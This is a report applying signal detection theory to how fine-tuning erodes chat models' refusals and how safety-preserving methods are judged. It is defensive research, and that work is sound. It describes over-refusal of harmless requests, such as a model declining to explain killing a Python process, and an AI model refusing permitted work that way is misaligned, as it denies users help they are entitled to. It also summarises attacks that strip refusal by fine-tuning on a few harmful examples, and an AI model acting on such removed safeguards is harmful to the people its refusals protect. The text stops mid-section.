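# Evaluating safety-preserving fine-tuning as a two-sided detection problem

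## Fine-tuning and the two ways refusal can go wrong

Safety-preserving fine-tuning trains a chat model further on new data while trying to keep its refusal of harmful requests intact. A chat model is a large language model that answers instructions in conversation, and developers train most of them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a poisoning. Companies then adapt these models to their own uses, such as answering in a bank's house style or writing code for a software firm's own framework. This can weaken refusal even when the new data contain nothing harmful, and researchers have proposed many methods to prevent it. Judging these methods requires measuring refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests separately, because a model that refuses more harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones.

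### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The pretrained model can continue a text but does not consistently help or decline, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on example requests with good responses, some of which are refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the chat model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without the second model. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the outcome as a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and then declines to carry it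 out. These steps are separate, and a model could in principle get worse at one and not the other.

In this report, fine-tuning means further training an already trained model on a smaller dataset for a particular use. It starts from the base model, which here means the chat model after safety training. (Some authors use that term for the pretrained model before any safety training.) Each training example pairs a request x with a wanted response y, and training adjusts the model's weights θ to minimise the loss −Σ log p(y | x; θ), which makes the wanted responses more probable. If the dataset consists of banking questions, no term in that sum measures how the model responds to requests about poisons, so nothing in the loss prevents training from changing the weights that produce refusals.

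Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, introduced a method that needs fewer, and most of the studies below use it. The method freezes the original weights and learns only a correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the correction is a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA, where B has r columns, A has r rows, and the rank r is small. At rank 8, the thin matrices for a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix hold 65,536 numbers in total, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the method could cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. The correction, called an adapter, stays separate from the original weights, so an engineer can alter it after training.

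### Why harmless data weakens refusal

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on Alpaca, a public collection of about 50,000 ordinary instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the responses from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of responses with the most harmful score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Fine-tuning on Dolly, another everyday dataset, weakened safety somewhat less. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened it more. Deliberately harmful data had a much larger effect, and ten examples were enough to raise GPT-3.5 Turbo's share to 88.8%.

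Those models are long out of date, but the effect also appears in newer ones. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions, one after another, in all six possible orders. Every order ended with more harmful compliance than the base model. On average, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. Llama's final share ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order, and the sequences that ended with science questions had the worst results.

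Fine-tuning does not always erode safety, however. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small chat models on harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 safety questions. Safety generally fell during the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered. By the fifth pass the two largest models were about as safe as at the start, one was safer, and only the smallest was worse on average. The conclusions also depended on the choice of test questions and of judge, the model that labels each answer.

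Researchers still disagree about why fine-tuning can weaken refusal. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model forgets its safety training as it learns something else, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with training for harmlessness. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects later proposals, including that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a response, or on a small share of the weights, so a modest change can disrupt it. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a model that learns to answer harmless requests it used to refuse can start answering harmful ones too. Ordinary benign data did comparatively modest damage in their experiments.

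These accounts differ on which part of the model fine-tuning damages. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) locates the damage on the output side, in a routing mechanism that implements refusal, and argues that this also explains why lost refusal can be recovered. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, report that the model's internal representations of harmful requests drift away from the region associated with refusal, although their main demonstration used ten harmful examples and so may not carry over to benign data. If the representations degrade, the fine-tuned model may be worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, but if only the output side changes, it may distinguish them as well as before and refuse less often.

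### The families of safety-preserving methods

The simplest remedy is to add safety examples, mostly harmful requests paired with refusals, to the new training data. Researchers call this replay when the examples stand in for the earlier safety training. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found that about 3% of such examples made an instruction-following model substantially safer, but too many made it refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Qi and colleagues found that mixing 500 safety examples into Alpaca reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning from 31.8% to 19.7%, still far above the 5.5% it started from. The extra examples also require more computation, according to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026).

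Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs, in this case the base model's. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) stored the safety-trained model's raw output scores on a set of harmful requests, then penalised the squared difference between those scores and the model's scores during fine-tuning. Replay trains the model on supplied refusals, whereas distillation trains it to copy whatever the base model did, which Ruellan and Benavides-Prado stress can include complying with harmful requests and refusing benign ones.

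*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) edits the adapter after training. It subtracts the pretrained model's weights from the chat model's, layer by layer, and treats the difference V as the direction of safety training. It then projects each layer's correction ΔW onto the space that V defines, and keeps the projected version if its cosine similarity to the original correction is below a set threshold. The method needs only the two sets of weights, with no extra data or further training.

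RefusalGuard constrains a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes a request. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri first find a small set of directions among the base model's activations that govern refusal. They then adapt the model by learning edits to its activations, and penalise the part of each edit that falls along those directions, so that the model learns the new task through other directions.

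A last family of methods freezes some of the model's layers, its successive stages of computation, and trains the rest. It draws on evidence such as *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, which identifies a small run of middle layers as crucial for distinguishing malicious requests from normal ones. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), a Llama-2 chat model fine-tuned on ten examples designed to make it obedient complied with 99.8% of harmful requests. Freezing the bottom three layers reduced this to 79.6%, and freezing the bottom six reduced it to 1.2%. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that freezing can help when a few harmful examples get into the data by accident, but not when someone deliberately tries to remove refusal.

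### Two requests, two errors

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) pairs a question about how to kill a person with one about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. The first request is harmful, while the second is a borderline-benign prompt, a harmless request worded to resemble a harmful one.

A model commits harmful compliance when it gives a harmful answer to a harmful request, such as usable advice on killing a person. Its harmful-compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Papers often call this the attack success rate, even when the test only involves asking. A model commits a false refusal when it declines a benign request, such as explaining how to stop a program. The share of benign requests it refuses is its false-refusal rate, or over-refusal rate.

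Either error is easy to eliminate if the other is ignored. A model that answers every prompt never commits a false refusal, and Röttger and colleagues observe that one that refuses every prompt would be perfectly harmless but completely useless. They also tested Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was released with little safety training. It fully refused 0.8% of their harmless prompts and complied with even the most unsafe ones. When they put a short safety instruction before each conversation, without changing the model's weights, it complied with fewer unsafe prompts, but its full refusals of harmless ones rose to 9.6%.

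### What the test sets contain

Studies in this area often use four public test sets, two of which contain only harmful requests. AdvBench, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), has 500 harmful behaviours written as instructions. Most safety-trained models refuse these when asked directly, so a high refusal rate on AdvBench is fairly easy to achieve.

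HarmBench is broader, with 510 behaviours in seven categories, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment. Mazeika and colleagues summarised the usage policies of four AI companies and used the summary to write behaviours that most reasonable people would not want a public model to exhibit. Of these, 400 are text and 110 come with an image. The text behaviours include 100 that ask for copyrighted material and 100 that refer to an accompanying passage. Studies of refusal often use only part of the set. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, for example, dropped the copyright items and kept 240 requests.

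XSTest contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues wrote the safe prompts by hand, 25 for each of ten types of misleading resemblance to unsafe requests, such as words with a second meaning, figures of speech, violence inside a video game, questions about historical events and private details of fictional characters. They then made the unsafe prompts by changing the safe ones as little as possible. The unsafe prompts are mainly meant to catch models that comply with everything, and Röttger and colleagues do not offer them as a full test of safety. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the safe prompts have also become easy, with a model such as Llama-3-70b able to answer nearly all of them properly.

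OR-Bench used automation to produce 80,000 borderline-benign prompts in ten categories, along with 600 toxic ones. Cui and colleagues had Mixtral, a lightly restricted model, write toxic requests and then rewrite each into five meant to sound risky but be harmless, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. Three other models voted on which rewrites were safe. A hard subset contains about 1,000 safe prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. Because these prompts were chosen for having been refused, false-refusal rates on the hard subset are high by design and are a poor guide to how often a model refuses ordinary users.

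Cui and colleagues ran 32 models on the hard subset and the toxic prompts. Models that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. Newer models tended to refuse fewer harmless prompts than their predecessors, but later versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo also refused fewer toxic ones.

Fine-tuning results have the same ambiguity. If a new method cuts harmful compliance on HarmBench from 30% to 5%, the model may have become better at recognising harmful requests while still explaining how to kill a Python process, or it may have become more likely to refuse anything with the word "kill" in it. HarmBench contains no benign requests, so the score is the same either way. Signal detection theory, a body of methods from psychophysics and medical screening, measures the two changes separately. Discrimination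 (d′) is how well the model distinguishes harmful requests from benign ones, and criterion (c) is how readily it refuses. With these measures, one can ask which change lowered harmful compliance in a published result.

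## Refusal described as a detector

Radar engineers, psychologists and radiologists had to separate skill at detection from readiness to raise the alarm long before chat models existed. The National Academies' *ROC Analysis* gives the example of a radar operator in the Second World War who had to decide whether a blip on the screen was a German bomber, a friendly plane or noise. An operator who reports every faint blip misses few bombers but raises many false alarms, while one who waits for a strong blip raises few false alarms but misses more bombers. The number of bombers each operator reports is therefore a poor measure of who reads the screen better.

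### From radar to medicine

Peterson, Birdsall and Fox published a mathematical theory of detection for electronic signals in 1954. Around the same time, according to *Statistical Decision Theory*, researchers at MIT and the University of Michigan began applying these ideas to human behaviour as well as machines. Psychophysicists, who study how physical stimuli produce sensations, could now ask whether a listener who reports more faint tones has better hearing or says yes more readily. David Green and John Swets set out the approach in their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, which papers on language models still cite.

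Radiologists came to the theory through a failed comparison. Krupinski (2017) recounts in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* that, soon after the war, researchers tried to find out which of four imaging techniques was best for tuberculosis screening. They could not pick one because the readers disagreed too much with one another and with their own earlier readings. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) attributes part of such disagreement to response bias, meaning that some radiologists needed less evidence than others to call an image positive. Lee Lusted introduced the theory's methods into medicine in the 1960s. From 1988 on, Swets argued that yes-or-no diagnoses in very different fields rest on one general process. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) applied this view to breast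 cancer, HIV tests, cracks in aircraft wings and predictions of violence.

### Harmful requests as signals

A chat model can be treated as a detector, with a harmful request as the signal and a benign request as the noise. A refusal counts as the response "signal present", and anything else counts as "signal absent". This gives four possible outcomes.

| | Model refuses | Model does not refuse |
|---|---|---|
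| **Harmful request** | Hit | Miss (harmful compliance) |
| **Benign request** | False alarm (false refusal) | Correct rejection |

The standard name for the last outcome, "correct rejection", is confusing here because it means that the model answers a benign request. The detector rejects the hypothesis that the request is harmful.

Each row of the table contains only one independent number. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests misses the other 10%, and a model that refuses 10% of benign requests answers the other 90%. The hit rate H and the false-refusal rate FA therefore describe the whole table, and together are the model's operating point. A miss is equivalent to harmful compliance only if every non-refusal to a harmful request does harm. The invented examples below assume this.

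In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied the same mapping to 13 language models, treating unsafe requests as signals and refusals as positive responses.

### Two curves and a threshold

Errors happen because the evidence is ambiguous. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with glaucoma, an eye disease often accompanied by high eye pressure. In their made-up figures, normal eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and eyes with glaucoma have pressures from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 and above will miss some patients and misdiagnose some healthy people. Lowering the cut-off to 25 catches more patients but also misdiagnoses more healthy people.

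Applied to refusal, the theory assumes that a model's computation on each request yields a graded amount of evidence that the request is harmful, and that the model refuses when this amount exceeds a threshold. Unlike a doctor testing eye pressure, researchers do not measure this amount directly. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that the same is usually true in psychology, where only the listener knows how loud a tone seemed. Researchers instead infer the arrangement of the curves from the rates of yes and no responses.

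The drawing below shows such an arrangement for a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of benign ones. Horizontal position shows the amount of evidence, and the height of each curve shows how often requests of that kind produce that amount.

```
               benign          harmful
                bbbbb     |     hhhhh
              bb     bb   |   hh     hh
             b         b  |  h         h
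           bb           bb|hh           hh
          b               |               h
        bb              hh|bb              hh
    bbbb            hhhh  |  bbbb            hhhh
--------------------------+--------------------------
     complies         threshold         refuses
```

The hit rate is the share of the harmful curve to the right of the threshold, and the false-refusal rate is the share of the benign curve to the right of it. Moving the threshold left raises both rates, and moving it right lowers both. Raising the hit rate while lowering the false-refusal rate requires reducing the overlap between the curves.

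### The formulas

Two numbers describe the drawing. Discrimination, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. Criterion, c, is the distance from the point midway between the peaks to the threshold, in the same units. Both follow from the observed rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z takes a share and returns the point on a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has that share of the area under the curve to its left, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. The function Φ turns a point back into a share, which is why many authors write z as Φ⁻¹.

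To derive the formulas, we place the peak of the benign curve at 0 and the peak of the harmful curve at d′, give both curves a standard deviation of 1, and call the threshold t. The share of benign requests above t is Φ(−t), so t = −z(FA). The share of harmful requests above t is Φ(d′ − t), so z(H) = d′ − t. Substituting −z(FA) for t gives d′ = z(H) − z(FA). The midpoint between the peaks is d′/2, so c = t − d′/2 = −[z(H) + z(FA)]/2.

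A d′ of 0 means the model refuses harmful and benign requests equally often, and larger values mean better discrimination. A c of 0 puts the threshold halfway, where the two error rates are equal. A negative c means the model refuses readily, and a positive c means it is reluctant to refuse. Some papers leave out the minus sign, which reverses this reading, so anyone comparing values of c across papers has to check the formula first.

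Holding d′ fixed while the threshold moves produces a curve of operating points, the ROC curve. The letters stand for "receiver operating characteristic", a name left over from radar. Its equation comes from solving the formula for d′ for the hit rate:

H = Φ[Φ⁻¹(FA) + d′]

The table shows what this equation gives for two values of d′.

| False-refusal rate | Hit rate at d′ = 2.56 | Hit rate at d′ = 3.29 |
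|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59% | 83% |
| 5% | 82% | 95% |
| 10% | 90% | 98% |
| 30% | 98% | 99.7% |

Many papers report the area under the ROC curve instead of d′. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request produces more evidence of harm than a randomly chosen benign one. It is 0.5 for a model that cannot tell harmful requests from benign ones and 1 for a model that always can. Under the bell-curve assumptions, the difference between the two amounts of evidence has mean d′ and standard deviation √2, so the area is Φ(d′/√2). At d′ = 2.56, the area is about 0.965.

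All these formulas assume that the two curves are normal (bell-shaped) and equally wide. If they are not, d′ changes as the threshold moves, even though the overlap stays the same. Testing whether the curves are equally wide requires several operating points from the same model.

### Three invented models

Suppose that a developer has to choose between three fine-tuned models.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
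|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (H) | 90% | 98% | 95% |
| Harmful compliance | 10% | 2% | 5% |
| Benign requests refused (FA) | 10% | 30% | 5% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 2.56 | 2.58 | 3.29 |
| Criterion (c) | 0 | −0.76 | 0 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.990 |

Models A and B distinguish harmful from benign requests almost equally well. For Model A, d′ is 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56, and for Model B it is 2.05 − (−0.52), or 2.58 when calculated from unrounded values. Model B complies with 2% of harmful requests and Model A with 10%, so a test made up only of harmful requests would make Model B look five times as safe. Model B complies less often because its threshold for refusing is lower, which also makes its false-refusal rate three times as high. If the developer could lower Model A's threshold until it refused 30% of benign requests, the ROC equation predicts that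 it would refuse 98% of harmful ones, as Model B does.

Model B's 8 extra points of correct refusals cancel out its 20 extra points of false ones because z corrects for the fact that percentages near 0 or 100 are harder to move than percentages in the middle. On a bell curve, going from 90% to 98% takes a shift of 0.77 standard deviations, and going from 10% to 30% takes 0.76. Summaries without this correction, such as the average share of correct decisions or Youden's J (the hit rate minus the false-refusal rate), would rank Model B below Model A.

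Model C improves on Model A because it makes fewer errors of both kinds. It complies with more harmful requests than Model B, so it would rank second on a leaderboard that listed only harmful compliance. But if its threshold were adjustable, Model C could match Model B's 98% refusal rate on harmful requests while refusing about 11% of benign requests instead of 30%.

Swets and colleagues give a medical example with the same structure as Models A and B. A radiologist who orders further tests whenever the probability of breast cancer exceeds 5% might catch 80% of cancers and alarm 20% of the women without cancer. Lowering the cut-off to 2% might catch 95% and alarm 50%. They present this as a change of threshold at constant accuracy, and the rates are consistent with that, since d′ barely changes, from 1.68 to 1.64, while c falls from 0 to −0.82 (author's calculation from their rates).

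### The same loss of safety from two causes

The measures are just as useful for describing damage. Suppose that fine-tuning on banking questions raises Model A's harmful compliance from 10% to 39%. If its false-refusal rate also falls from 10% to about 1%, d′ is still 2.56 but c has risen from 0 to 1, which means the model refuses both kinds of request less often but distinguishes them as well as before. If the false-refusal rate stays at 10%, d′ falls to 1.56 because the model distinguishes them less well.

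The two cases call for different repairs. If only the criterion has moved, making the model readier to refuse, for example with a safety instruction before each conversation, could in principle restore the original 90% hit rate and 10% false-alarm rate. If discrimination has fallen, restoring the 90% hit rate this way would mean refusing 39% of benign requests. Stanislaw and Todorov describe the same problem in factories, where quality inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in response bias, and the remedies factories adopted for it would fail if the inspectors had instead become less able to see the faults.

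These numbers describe behaviour, though, and do not identify which part of the model changed. If fine-tuning lowered the evidence of harm by the same amount for every request and left the threshold alone, the refusal rates would be the same as if the threshold had risen. A rise in c with d′ unchanged could therefore come from damage on the output side or from a uniform drift in the model's representations. When discrimination changes too, c does not isolate the threshold either. In the second case above, c rises from 0 to 0.5 even if the threshold has not moved, because c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, which shifts as the harmful curve moves closer to the benign one.

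### What the measures have shown in language models

Gupta and Tanwisuth varied the system prompt, the instruction a model receives before the user's request, and kept the requests the same. Average c was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing unsafe requests and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering directly, and it was lower with the refusal prompts in all 13 models. Discrimination varied less from prompt to prompt. It averaged 2.46 with the answering prompts and 2.25 with prompts that told the model to rely on evidence, and which prompt did better depended on the model. Differences between models were much larger. The evidence is stronger for the ten open-weight models, which got 850 requests each, than for the three proprietary ones, which got samples of 28 to 30. Even so, the pattern is what one would expect if an instruction mainly moves a threshold.

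*AgentAbstain* (2026) applied the formulas to AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools and sometimes should abstain from acting. Here a hit is an abstention on a task where the agent should abstain. Between two generations of DeepSeek's model, d′ barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.32, while c rose from 0.49 to 0.76, so the newer model was more inclined to act but little better at distinguishing when to abstain. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, c rose from 0.13 to 0.47 and d′ from 1.37 to 1.78, so the newer model was both more inclined to act and clearly better at making that distinction.

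In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) used the same measures to study how well models predict their own refusals, and found d′ values between 2.4 and 3.5.

### Rates of 0 and 1

The formulas break down when a model refuses every harmful request or no benign ones, because z(1) is infinite and z(0) is minus infinity. This comes up often with safety-trained models on easy test sets. The usual remedy in this literature is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests, separately for harmful and benign requests, before computing the rates:

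H = (refused harmful requests + 0.5) / (harmful requests + 1)

FA = (refused benign requests + 0.5) / (benign requests + 1)

Its advocates recommend applying it to every model in a comparison, even those whose rates are not extreme. An older method changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of requests. Stanislaw and Todorov call this the most common remedy but cite evidence that it biases d′ and may work less well.

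Neither correction adds information that the test did not collect. If a model refuses every harmful request, its corrected hit rate is 99.0% on a test with 50 such requests, 99.75% with 200 and 99.95% with 1,000. The corresponding values of z(H) are 2.33, 2.81 and 3.29. At the same false-refusal rate, d′ is almost one unit higher on the longest test than on the shortest, even though the model refused every harmful request on both. That gap is larger than the one between Models A and C. A d′ that depends on a perfect score is best read as a sign that the test was too easy or too short to measure the model, and it is not comparable with a d′ from a test of a different size.

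### Four premises

In the detection view, a safety-preserving method improves discrimination if its operating point lies above the comparison model's ROC curve, and only moves the threshold if that point lies on the curve. This view depends on four premises, any of which could fail for a language model.

1. Refusal compares a graded quantity with a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the theory's basic model as an observer who reports a signal whenever a single amount of evidence exceeds a threshold. A model might instead react to a list of alarming words, or refuse partly at random. The difference matters, because Swets and colleagues explicitly assume that a diagnostician does not produce more positive decisions by making them on randomly chosen cases. If Model A raised its hit rate to 98% by refusing a random 80% of the requests it would otherwise have answered, it would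 end up refusing 82% of benign requests, not 30%.

2. Requests can be sorted into harmful and benign. Krupinski notes that ROC analysis needs two mutually exclusive conditions and some standard of truth for deciding which one holds. Radiologists can often check an image against a tissue sample, and where no definitive test exists, they turn to a panel of experts. Requests to a chat model have no tissue sample. A question about how to open a lock without the key may come from a burglar or from someone locked out at home, and the words can be identical.

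3. Answers can be sorted into refusals and the rest. Gupta and Tanwisuth labelled responses with six categories, including requests for clarification and safe help, meaning limited assistance that avoids the dangerous part. For the detection analysis they had to count everything except a refusal as a negative response. A model that meets a harmful request with safe advice therefore scores a miss, the same as one that hands over the recipe.

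4. The two errors can be weighed against each other. Discrimination alone does not settle whether Model A or Model B is the better one to release, just as it does not settle which cut-off a mammography clinic should use. In the clinic, the lower cut-off finds 15 more of every 100 cancers and alarms 30 more of every 100 women without cancer, and choosing between the cut-offs means putting a value on each outcome. Without such values, a developer can still say that Model C beats Model A, but cannot choose between A and B.

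## What a single number hides

A fine-tuning paper needs to report at least three numbers: how often the model complies with harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones, and how well it performs its new task. Of the four papers described next, all from 2025 and 2026, two measure all three. Four papers are too few to show what is usual in the field, but they show which measurements some papers leave out.

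### What recent papers report

Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, fine-tune a model on customers' data while a second, safety-trained model acts as its teacher. The teacher removes harmful examples from the data and supplies refusals for the student to imitate. In one test a tenth of the customer's 1,000 examples were harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that gave harmful answers to 16.2% of test requests and solved 39.9% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while the model with a teacher scored 1.0% and 49.0%. The main results consist of these two measures throughout. (The abbreviation FA in their tables means fine-tuning accuracy, not false refusals.)

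Ham and colleagues do report how often the teacher's filter errs. It caught 99.9% of the harmful prompts mixed in with AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, but it also flagged 23% of the harmless ones. A false flag at that stage removes an example from the training data and doesn't affect a user, so the 23% doesn't estimate how often the finished model refuses harmless requests. It is high enough, though, to be a good reason to measure that rate.

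For RefusalGuard, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri list five safety metrics, all measured on harmful prompts. After training on ten harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate on AdvBench of 70.5% with ordinary LoRA and 0.85% with RefusalGuard. They also report refusal rates of 29.5% and 99.15%, but these add no information because they are 100% minus the attack success rates.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri acknowledge that an overly restrictive method could preserve refusal trivially by making the model less responsive in general, and they offer task scores as a check. On GSM8K, accuracy was 76% with LoRA and 67% with RefusalGuard, which rules out a model that refuses everything. But task scores are a poor check on over-refusal because maths problems do not resemble harmful requests. A model that declines to explain how to kill a Python process loses no marks for it on GSM8K.

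Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned five code-writing models on 300 harmful examples, with and without a defence that keeps pulling the model's responses to eight fixed harmful prompts back towards refusal. Harmful compliance on three sets of malicious coding requests averaged 95.1% without the defence and 23.1% with it. The defended models fully refused an average of 2.7% of XSTest's harmless prompts and scored 10 points higher than the undefended ones on HumanEval, a programming test. The low false-refusal rate makes it unlikely that the defence works by refusing anything that sounds bad. It is weaker evidence about security work, because XSTest covers general kinds of misleading wording and could miss a model that refuses many legitimate questions about malware.

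*Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (Shen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on harmful prompts, three sets of ordinary tasks, and two sets of harmless prompts that sound risky. The method intervenes while the model writes and doesn't change its weights, so it isn't fine-tuning, but the same tests would suit a fine-tuning method.

### Harmful compliance alone

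A model that refuses every request has a harmful-compliance rate of 0%, and so does a model that fine-tuning has damaged so badly that it produces only gibberish. Tian and colleagues use a judge that first sets aside unusable responses, such as empty or unrelated ones, which they then count as failed attacks. This is reasonable, since gibberish doesn't help an attacker, but it means the rate can also fall because the model has broken down. A task score helps identify breakdown, but it doesn't help distinguish better recognition of harmful requests from a greater tendency to refuse.

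Radiologists faced the same problem with computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check again. The marks may draw attention to a cancer the radiologist would have missed, but they also fall on harmless tissue. Counting only the cancers found would make the software look useful even if it only made radiologists more willing to recall women for further tests. A 2007 study by Fenton and colleagues measured both errors at American clinics with and without the software. After clinics adopted it, radiologists recalled more women who did not have cancer, while the rise in the share of cancers they caught was too small to distinguish from chance. Overall accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve, was lower with the software.

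### Scores that combine both errors

Several summaries use both rates and still give only one number. The table applies them to the three invented models from the previous section.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 98% | 95% |
| False-refusal rate | 10% | 30% | 5% |
| Overall refusal rate, if half the requests are harmful | 50% | 64% | 50% |
| Average of the two error rates | 10% | 16% | 5% |
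| Average error, with misses weighted five times as heavily | 10% | 6.7% | 5% |
| Hits divided by false refusals | 9 | 3.3 | 19 |
| Youden's J | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 2.56 | 2.58 | 3.29 |

The overall refusal rate is the least informative of these. Models A and C both refuse half of all requests, but Model C makes half as many errors as Model A. The rate rises whether a model refuses more harmful requests or more benign ones, so neither a high nor a low rate is good in itself.

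A lower weighted error rate is better, but the ranking of models depends on the weights. Model A has the lower rate if the two errors count equally, while Model B does if a miss counts more than 2.5 times as much as a false refusal. A developer who knows how serious each error is can use such a score to choose a model for release. However, a better score doesn't show that a method improved detection, because moving the threshold alone can improve the score.

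Plain accuracy, the share of all requests handled correctly, is also a weighted score, and the test set's mix of harmless and toxic prompts determines the weights. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 models on a version of OR-Bench with 80,359 harmless prompts and 655 toxic ones. A model that never refused would handle 99.2% of those prompts correctly.

Another popular score is hits divided by false alarms, which psychologists have debated at length in research on police lineups. In a lineup, a witness looks at a suspect among several people known to be innocent, called fillers. Police can show everyone at once or one at a time. Researchers long compared the two procedures by dividing the rate at which witnesses identified guilty suspects by the rate for innocent suspects. This ratio tended to favour showing people one at a time.

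In 2012 Wixted and Mickes objected that the ratio rises whenever witnesses become more cautious, even if they are no better at telling the guilty from the innocent. The same thing happens along Model A's ROC curve. The ratio is 3.3 at a false-refusal rate of 30%, 9 at 10%, and 59 at 1%, where the hit rate has dropped to 59%. A cautious enough version of Model A would therefore score far above Model C, even though Model C is the better detector. Wixted and Mickes proposed comparing whole ROC curves instead, and the one-at-a-time procedure lost its apparent advantage on that measure.

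Gary Wells and other critics replied that a lineup is not a yes-or-no test, because a witness can also mistakenly pick a filler, whom nobody will prosecute. A procedure can therefore protect innocent suspects by diverting bad guesses onto fillers. An ROC curve drawn only from identifications of suspects will show this as better discrimination, even though the witnesses' memories are no better. The critics also defended the ratio for a different purpose. Courts want to know the odds that an identified suspect is guilty, which can be calculated by multiplying the ratio by the pre-lineup odds of guilt.

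Part of this reply applies to chat models, which also have more than two possible responses. A safe partial answer can absorb some of the error, as a filler does. The ratio is also useful for estimating how likely it is that a refused request was harmful. But it still doesn't measure how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Youden's J

Youden's J, the hit rate minus the false-refusal rate, has the same weakness as the equal-weight average error, because that average is (1 − J)/2. The weakness is easy to miss because no weights appear in J's formula. J also looks like the fairest of these scores, since it is 0 for a model that refuses everything or nothing and 1 for a perfect detector.

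In terms of d′ and c:

J = Φ(d′/2 − c) − Φ(−d′/2 − c)

For a fixed d′, J is highest when c is 0 and falls as the threshold moves in either direction. At Model A's d′ of 2.56, J is 0.80 when c is 0, 0.60 when c is 1 or −1, and 0.24 when c is 2 or −2. A drop in J after fine-tuning may therefore mean that discrimination has fallen, or only that the threshold has moved away from the midpoint. Two models can also have the same J but different d′. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and 19% of benign ones has the same J as Model A, 0.80, but its d′ is 3.20.

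*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compared rankings of real models by refusal rate and by J. It used 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Within each set, the task stays the same and only the target protein changes. The benign version uses a human protein, the borderline version uses one from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version uses a toxin or a protein from an organism under especially strict controls. In many other benchmarks, the harmful and benign prompts are about different subjects, so a model can separate them by topic. Matching the tasks makes that harder. The team also checked that the three versions did not differ noticeably in length.

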